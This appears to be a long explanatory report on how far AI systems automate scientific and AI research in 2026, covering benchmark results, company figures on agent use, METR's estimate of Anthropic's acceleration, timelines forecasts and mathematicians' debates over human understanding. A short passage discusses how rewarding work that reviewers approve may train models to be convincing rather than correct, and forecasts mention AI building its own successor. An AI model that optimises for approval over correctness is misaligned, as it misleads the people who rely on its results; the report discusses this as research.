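|---|---|---|
| Physics calculation that an expert has done | Software comparing numbers | 98% |
| Proof of a statement that someone has proved | Human referees | 9 of 10 |
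| Important open problem by Erdős | Lean | 3% in the official run |
| Known misbehaviour in AI models | Public tests | Beat the methods of 28 people |
| Open-ended question in AI research | Authors of the original paper | Both papers rejected |

But automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. AI scored lowest on the Erdős problems, even though they have the strictest checker, because everyone who had tried to solve them had failed. AI still did well on First Proof, which relies on human referees. It may matter more that somebody has already turned the question into a precise one that can feasibly be answered.

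Automatic checking still helps AI systems find their own mistakes and try again. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that a simple agent, which wrote a proof, ran Lean on it and revised it, could solve the same Erdős problems as their most capable agent, though it cost more on the hardest problems. Developers can also use a checker to train a model, by having it attempt a huge number of problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. This would be expensive if people had to check the answers.

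If AI's weakness elsewhere comes mainly from how developers train it, the weakness could fade as they learn to score other kinds of work. Mohammed Abouzaid, the Stanford mathematician who started First Proof, said that technology companies tend to focus on results they can measure automatically and often recast research questions to suit their systems, according to Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026). Eight months later, AI had improved greatly at written proofs, even though software can't yet grade them reliably. The AI reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' test also caught many of the faults that human experts found. Developers could try using such reviews in training, to teach agents to fix a bad study instead of apologizing for it.

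Progress within First Proof has been uneven, however, and even these systems are better at producing correct solutions than at explaining them. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten October solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative marks for clarity.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that another limit could be more lasting, because some research tasks are so vague and hard to supervise that people and AI agents may both overlook the same errors. If people then train a model by rewarding the work they approve of, they may teach it to be convincing instead of correct. Experts can make this kind of mistake, as the reviewers who overrated AI's research ideas did. People could wait to see which ideas work before rewarding them, but each project would then give only one piece of feedback, which might take a decade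 in drug development.

Slow feedback would make good judgement harder to learn, though not necessarily impossible. Human scientists learn it from a limited number of projects over a career, with no automatic checker, and they make errors that their colleagues also miss. The rapid gains of 2026 in proofs and calculations fit the training explanation better than a fixed limit. The evidence on choosing questions and designing studies is mainly a few rejected papers and one experiment with old models, which is too little to decide between the two explanations.

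Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their test on more papers with newer models. The rejections of 2026 would look temporary if the original authors began accepting the results. If the agents got faster at the engineering but still chose bad experiments, that would be better evidence of a limit that more training of the current kind doesn't remove.

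## AI companies' records of automated research, and forecasts of what comes next

Researchers at AI companies use agents all day on real research problems. OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on this work in September 2026, and METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic in November. The figures cover far more research than any controlled test, but each depends on a definition that headlines usually leave out.

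### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. The term means AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take an expert a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may have, so OpenAI could decide for itself when it had reached the goal.

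OpenAI did publish some data on how often coding agents succeeded. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with the agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

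This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction. It matters more for replacing researchers, because errors add up over a long project. An agent with an 80% chance of getting each step right will complete a ten-step project without help only about 11% of the time. With someone to correct each mistake, the same agent might finish nearly every project.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on them at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of output because three agents may spend a day on the same failed idea. Each researcher also ran more experiments than ever before, but researchers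 had much more computing power than in 2025.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of AI research that Epoch AI had defined: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they did more of everything, and technical help and monitoring had grown especially fast. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text. Measuring the amount of text probably understates planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also reports that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

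Agents seem to have replaced human help in one small area at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The company rates its work on another scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

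If a researcher asked Claude to find out why a training run kept failing, and Claude ran the tests and wrote a fix for the researcher to approve, the work would probably count as AL4. At AL5, Claude would have noticed the problem, decided it was worth solving and deployed the fix, all on its own. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and close collaboration was still much more common than work led by Claude.

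Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Its own models did the rating, as it acknowledges in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A model might give Claude too much credit, or miss a decision that people made in conversation and never wrote down. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the ratings.

The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but the scale may make the change in Claude's ability look larger than it was. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to AL4.

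Estimates of AI's share of research also depend heavily on what is counted. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. Three months later, Anthropic's own index put the share of research that Claude led at about a quarter.

### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

Both companies' figures show who does the work, but not how much faster AI improves as a result. An Anthropic policy treats a dramatic acceleration of the company's research as a warning sign, and for most of 2026 Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. Its estimate then rose from at least 1.5 times the old pace, in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in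 2027*.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

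Anthropic then invited in METR, and a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

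METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Those models make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, though thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. The pace had risen by 90% in total, so AI's help alone would have raised it by about 72%, to about 1.7 times the old pace.

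In informal Slack polls, employees estimated a much larger effect, with the best internal model making them about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. Both numbers could be roughly right if AI makes about 45% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, which would give an overall speed-up of 1.7.

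The doubling is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a true factor from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. The comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may also have been unusually slow.

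Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

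McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Researchers mostly use it as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project and had little confidence in this conclusion.

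### Real tasks and benchmark scores

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks people read too much into such numbers. In September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' best estimates imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong.

He argued from OpenAI's data that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and that each further improvement would cost more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that overall progress had sped up. METR's report weakens that last point, because it draws on unreleased models that Naam could not have known about. The other two are still open. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that progress has accelerated but that each step costs more than the one before, according to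 Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examined AI's task horizon using newer internal data from OpenAI and Google. The task horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. On benchmarks, the horizon has grown so fast that some forecasters expect AI to do tasks that would take a person years by 2027. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the horizon for 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

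Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, so the tasks are unusually tidy. Real work has unclear goals, missing information and colleagues who change their minds. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

METR and Naam can both be right, because METR measured how fast scores on tidy tasks were rising, while Naam looked at how long an agent could work on untidy ones. A company could double its pace on tidy tasks while its researchers still had to step in every few hours on untidy ones.

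The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the difference to shrink. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI suddenly became very good at, because both reward patiently trying a huge number of fairly obvious ideas. But a proof is either valid or not, whereas an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large and expensive training run.

OpenAI and Google have since made stronger claims. A personal blog, therandomarchivist's *2027*, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin described the company in October as "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The blog also reports that OpenAI rated a new model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, so a model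 could reach it without replacing any researchers.

### Who discovered the enzyme system

It is even harder to judge who did the work when a company announces a discovery in another field. On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a research group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, by the group's own account in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

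Both accounts could be accurate. Claude may have taken a step that the group had not, and it may have needed their four years of work to do so. Someone who watched only the last stage would see an AI system working with little supervision and might rate it AL4, but the full four years would look like a long human project with an AI contribution at the end.

An outsider would need three things to settle how autonomous Claude was: everything people had told it, including unpublished results, its full output, and a list of what the Copenhagen group already knew. The best comparison would be a second run of the same model without the group's findings. If that run reached the same result, the group's work would matter less to the claim of autonomy, though the group could still deserve credit for reaching the result first.

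This problem is common in science, where a supervisor's remark can be worth a year of a student's work yet appear nowhere in the paper. Conversations with AI at least leave a written record, though companies and researchers would have to agree to release it.

### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

Automated laboratories are easier to judge, because their operators usually log every experiment and can list what people did. In King's terms, a self-driving laboratory chooses, runs and analyses experiments within an area that people have defined, while an AI scientist would also form hypotheses and revise its theories.

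*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes one of the best-documented recent cases of automated research, a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Biologists can make proteins without living cells by breaking cells open and mixing their contents with energy sources, salts and DNA. The mixture's many ingredients affect one another, so finding a cheap recipe takes a lot of trial and error.

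GPT-5 designed batches of recipes. Software checked that each design was complete and physically possible. Robots at Ginkgo's laboratory mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, about 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also produced 27% more protein from the same volume. People picked the protein and the goal, and the AI chose the experiments. During the experiments, people also improved the laboratory's procedures, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

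OpenAI and Ginkgo showed the saving for only one protein in one type of mixture, and OpenAI acknowledged that other proteins and mixtures still needed testing. The companies chose a convenient protein that glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness. They also measured the savings themselves, and both have a commercial interest in automated laboratories.

By King's definitions this was a self-driving laboratory. Like the agents that reduced misbehaviour in AI models, GPT-5 had a clear score to improve. It didn't have to decide whether cheaper protein was worth pursuing. For such tasks, a laboratory could already run without a scientist planning each round of experiments.

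### What the forecasters are forecasting

Recent forecasts and surveys give dates from 2027 to 2116. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree, and partly because they are often predicting different events.

The earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development. The group defines its milestones by whether a company would rather give up its human staff or its AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Under the definition in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather have a research team made up only of AI than a team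 of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

AI would displace human researchers only if adding the best of them to the AI team made no difference. Neither milestone meets that standard, because a company might prefer AI alone to people alone and still get the best results from both together.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher would not fully displace human researchers either, since the system would work under human supervision. The target is also a goal rather than a prediction, and companies set goals partly to motivate staff and impress investors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts an AI system that can create its own successor with no human involvement. That would come closer to displacing human researchers, but only in AI research.

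A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers measures AI progress by the length of the research projects AI can automate. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, so he has reasons to draw attention to fast progress other than selling it.

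Other forecasts are about general ability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. The easier list includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game, and the harder one includes assembling a model car. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when they could take over every occupation (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

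| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company prefers AI alone to the best researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
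| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others, September 2026 | AI automates research projects lasting months | Mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the easier list of tests | August 2028 |
| Clark, 2026 | AI can build its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the harder list of tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
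| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording alone can affect forecasts. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better should also be able to do every occupation better. Yet AI researchers' answers to the question about tasks and the question about occupations were 69 years apart. They may have pictured abstract puzzles when they read "task" and a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". A survey that asks only one of these questions can make AI researchers seem to expect automation much sooner or later than they do.

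Different definitions explain only part of the gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is nearly the same as the Forecasting Research Institute's, since white-collar work is mostly non-physical. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. If half of that chance falls before 2050, their probability by then is roughly 40%. The AI Futures Project gives a similar probability that its own milestone will arrive before 2028.

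Part of this gap comes from how the institute judges the event, because a panel could argue for years about whether it has happened. Timing also contributes, since the experts answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and the METR report. The institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the gap is more than 20 years, so most of it probably reflects a real disagreement about how quickly AI will go from doing well on benchmarks to doing whole jobs.

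One new piece of evidence can also move a forecast by years. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found little reason to change their dates again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They did switch to extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew what task horizon an Automated Coder would need. After METR published its report, Eli Lifland moved his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

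They reasoned that AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on METR's tentative 80%, a guess based on evidence nobody else can see. Even thezvi, who expects rapid progress, warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

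The group's 2027 date also assumes that no one deliberately slows development much. A partial slowdown might achieve little. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it allocated to Astra-type models in the training it analysed fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

Few of these forecasts cover laboratory science. The AI Futures Project, OpenAI and Clark mainly predict what will happen to AI research, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical. King describes a challenge that does include laboratory science, which is to develop AI by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. He thinks progress is ahead of schedule, but he builds such systems himself.

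### How earlier forecasts turned out

One prominent forecast about AI and mathematics has already resolved. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI working alone, at a cost comparable to a human expert's, would not be able to write math papers as good as the best few published in 2025. He offered three-to-one odds, which make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning.

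Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* recounts that Litt conceded the bet in 2026, years before the deadline. His concession is better evidence than a company's announcement would be, because he was the sceptic and had money at stake. But it covers only the writing of excellent papers, and Litt still saw some kinds of high-quality research that the models couldn't do. He expected them to manage those in "(not too much) time".

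Forecasters have underestimated progress elsewhere too. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than most, had given an acceleration like the one in 2026 only about a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to thezvi.

Naam's comparison of task horizons suggests that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated how long AI could work on real research without help. The forecasts that proved too cautious concerned proofs and benchmark scores, where the AI gets a clear question and someone can check the answer.

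## Arguments that human scientists keep an essential role

Many researchers expect people to remain essential to science however well AI does on benchmarks. They give three main reasons, and a critic would need something different to defeat each one:

1. People have abilities that AI lacks. An AI system that showed the same abilities would defeat this argument.
2. Science exists so that people can understand the world. No AI discovery could defeat this argument. A critic would have to reject the aim, or show that people could achieve it without doing the research.
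3. People must choose the aims of science and answer for its results. A critic would have to show that machines could properly take over these duties, or that the people who keep them need not be scientists.

### Whether only people create new concepts

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", a term they borrow for ideas already within reach of existing knowledge, such as a new combination of two known methods. But people at their best, they argue, create new conceptual frames, which let a field ask questions that nobody could have asked before. Newton did this when he explained the motions of the planets and of falling objects with the same laws.

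Some of the same researchers built Denario, a system of cooperating AI agents that analyses data and tests hypotheses. In one demonstration, Denario identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect. The researchers expect such systems to search far more theories than people can.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis writes that neither the proof nor the exact statement of one of his theorems was difficult. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to express. In most tests of AI, a person has already done that part.

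Some testimony already counts against the argument from ability. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) writes that the AI systems he has worked with produce "beautiful new ideas" and do more than carry out familiar arguments quickly. This is one researcher's impression, and a beautiful idea can still be close to what people already knew. The chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero suggest that a machine can form useful concepts that people lack, but AlphaZero formed them within a game that people had invented.

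Better evidence would be a concept that an AI system introduced without a hint and researchers adopted because it let them ask new questions. Someone could also train a model only on texts from before 1905 and see whether it arrives at relativity. This test would be hard to run well, because fewer texts survive from then and the testers would know the answer they were hoping for.

Defenders of the argument would have to say in advance what counts as a new frame. Jimenez and colleagues note that differential geometry, which mathematicians had developed decades earlier, gave Einstein the language for general relativity. A critic who dismissed an AI system's new concept as a mere recombination of old ones could say much the same about Einstein's.

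Claims about what AI can't do have also become outdated quickly. In August 2026 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that the most quoted successes of AI in mathematics were counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. A counterexample is a single object that breaks a supposed rule, so a system can keep guessing until it finds one, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Three months later Claude and Alpöge had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

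Even if the argument from ability is right, it may apply to very few jobs. Jimenez and colleagues think that paradigm shifts are rare and that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers explore the adjacent possible, meaning ideas one step beyond what is already known. If AI took over these ordinary papers, only a few people would still have work that a machine couldn't do. They would also lose the routine research that scientists now learn from.

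Some leading mathematicians don't expect even that much to last. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that AI would "very shortly" be better than professional mathematicians at their current work (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). The reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the congress where the medal was awarded. Even those who thought AI might eventually surpass them at everything said that people would still have reasons to do mathematics.

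### A case for human research that assumes AI is better

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) try to explain why human scientists keep an essential role in science as a whole. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of research, so improvements at those tasks can't disprove their arguments. They don't assume that AI shares human values.

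Heidari and Mohseni argue that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding". Understanding is collective when the members of a community can together explain and challenge scientific claims, even if no member understands everything, and durable if they pass that ability on to the next generation. They value such understanding for its own sake. They also think a society needs it to notice and correct mistakes, including those of its AI systems, and to decide for itself what to do.

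From this aim they derive a test with two parts:

1. **Human understanding.** Researchers may hand a task to AI only if their community can still explain the results, defend them and challenge them on its own, and won't lose the skills it needs for this.
2. **Human direction.** Accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

They apply it to each phase of research, including what they call investigation, in which researchers collect data, run experiments or prove theorems. How much people can delegate to AI depends on where the understanding comes from. In a review of a well-organized literature, understanding comes mainly from putting the studies together, so AI can find and screen them. An ethnographer learns through a relationship with the people in the study, so replacing the ethnographer with AI would change the research itself.

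Beginners should do the work without AI until they are competent. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help saved no significant time, and they later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding bugs.

Heidari and Mohseni would use "verified" for a machine-checked proof that nobody grasps, and "understood" only for results that people can explain, criticize, reproduce without the machine and extend to new problems. By this standard, the Riemann proof was verified but not yet understood as of early December 2026, because mathematicians could describe its outline but not explain its central estimate.

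One proposal is for papers to state whether anyone can explain a result that AI found, and whether the paper's own argument relies on a result that nobody can explain. Number theorists already do something similar. For decades they have published theorems "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", so that readers know the proofs would fail if the hypothesis were false.

The first part of the test is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows yet whether people will be able to follow the AI system's answer. The labels seem more practical than the rule about delegation, because researchers can apply them once they have seen the result. Companies are free to ignore both, and Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that good behaviour by the scientific community would not be enough.

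Their paper is itself an example of delegation to AI. Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test and of the definition of understanding, which she adopted with minor changes. Claude also identified four of the main objections. She wrote the thesis and the first draft herself, and by her own standard it matters most that she and Mohseni can defend the result. This fits their position, but it counts against the view that AI can't help to shape concepts.

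### Two declarations by mathematicians

Mathematicians made the argument from understanding in two public statements in 2026. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 2 June. A working group of 16 people wrote it in the eight months after a conference in Leiden. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,000 people had signed it when Gowers discussed it that summer in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*.

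The working group thinks AI threatens several values. A proof should explain a result as well as establish it, but AI can produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones. Authors should get credit for their ideas, but models often repeat published work without citing it. Experts should judge new results by shared standards, but companies announce theirs in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper. Mathematicians should choose their own questions, but the industry's involvement may draw them towards questions that suit AI.

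The declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for the correctness of their papers and not credit AI systems as authors. It says professional bodies might require a human description of the central arguments in a machine's proof, and should support laboratories that are independent of industry. It also calls on governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. Mathematicians and companies that work together should, it says, follow the profession's standards, and employees should be free to speak openly about company policy.

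The second statement was shorter and more alarmed in tone. On 8 September OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later 25 Fields medallists, including James Maynard, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, released the statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Within five days it had more than 7,200 signatories.

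The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to companies using those problems as benchmarks. They call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, they write, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until ideally it reached a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce solutions without the insight, and so fast that nobody will discuss and simplify them.

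The medallists ask mathematicians, AI companies and society at large to address the issues urgently, but unlike the Leiden working group, they propose no specific rules.

Tao's signature drew attention because he had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. In October, Tao told an audience at Caltech that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, described this harm in The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. He said that OpenAI's internal model had "solved entire research programmes", and that the young researchers working on them had had little time to adapt.

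### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks their objections will become less convincing over time. He argues that standards of proof and understanding have changed before, as when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs and the enormous classification of finite simple groups. Experts also routinely use theorems they have never fully understood, so he thinks they could build on machine-made proofs in the same way.

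Heidari and Mohseni answer a similar objection by arguing that when a mathematician relies on a theorem she hasn't studied, somebody else usually has, and she can ask that person what happens if she changes an assumption. With an AI proof, there may be nobody to ask. The classification of finite simple groups is evidence for both sides, since no individual could absorb the whole proof but the specialists understood it between them.

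Nguyen also points out that finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and that nobody misses it now that satellites have solved it. But in 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. The navy didn't need every sailor to have this skill. If the reason for keeping mathematicians is similar, a small number might be enough.

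M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, published his reply alongside Nguyen's. He agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames universities as well as companies. Universities have long judged researchers by how many papers they publish, he writes, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing them. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to demand reform. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, the computational biologist Lior Pachter (2026) similarly says the profession has not taken great care of its students or ideas, which the medallists call its most precious resources.

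The medallists could be right about the purpose of mathematics even if they are hypocrites. But their hypocrisy would mean that AI has made an old problem worse, and that restraint by the companies would not solve it.

Doğan's other objection is more serious. He asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain bad at explaining them. The referees of First Proof found that current systems explain less well than they prove, but developers may be able to train them to explain better. If they succeed, mathematicians could have the understanding that the medallists want without doing the research. The argument from understanding would then justify teaching and studying mathematics, but not necessarily having people prove new theorems.

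The medallists could reply that people learn most by working on a problem themselves. Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, gives an example in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). When he was about 11, he tried to prove part of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to a third (and likewise for higher powers). He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

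| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He found by experiment that repeatedly taking the differences between successive *n*th powers always ends in a constant, 1 × 2 × … × *n*, or 6 for cubes. This didn't help him with Fermat's theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

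The story supports the idea that people learn through struggle, but not that the problems must be unsolved. Leonhard Euler had dealt with the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and the young Gowers learned from working on it because he didn't know that. Students could learn from problems that AI had already solved, if they didn't look up the answers. It might be harder to persuade adults to spend years on a solved problem.

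Gowers had a different reason for not signing. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want above all to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, to those who want understanding and see problems as a means to it. He counts himself among the problem-solvers and is unwilling to tell them that their temperament is wrong. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and fears that it will leave the profession bitterly divided. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models but has never paid him.

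If Gowers is right, mathematicians do not all share one purpose, so AI could affect them differently. Those who love understanding might enjoy a good explanation from a machine, but those who love solving problems lose more, because a problem that AI has solved is no longer open, however well the machine explains it.

### Whether to act on results that people can't follow

Chess players already take advice that they can't fully explain. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, a grandmaster who wants to win would be foolish to reject a strong program's recommended sacrifice only because it looks odd. The grandmaster can also consult the program on the moves that follow.

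A player at the board can't consult the program. If she has memorized its move and her opponent replies unexpectedly, she has to continue alone from a position she doesn't understand. So a result that nobody can follow is safer to act on when people can keep consulting the system that produced it than when they must adapt the result themselves.

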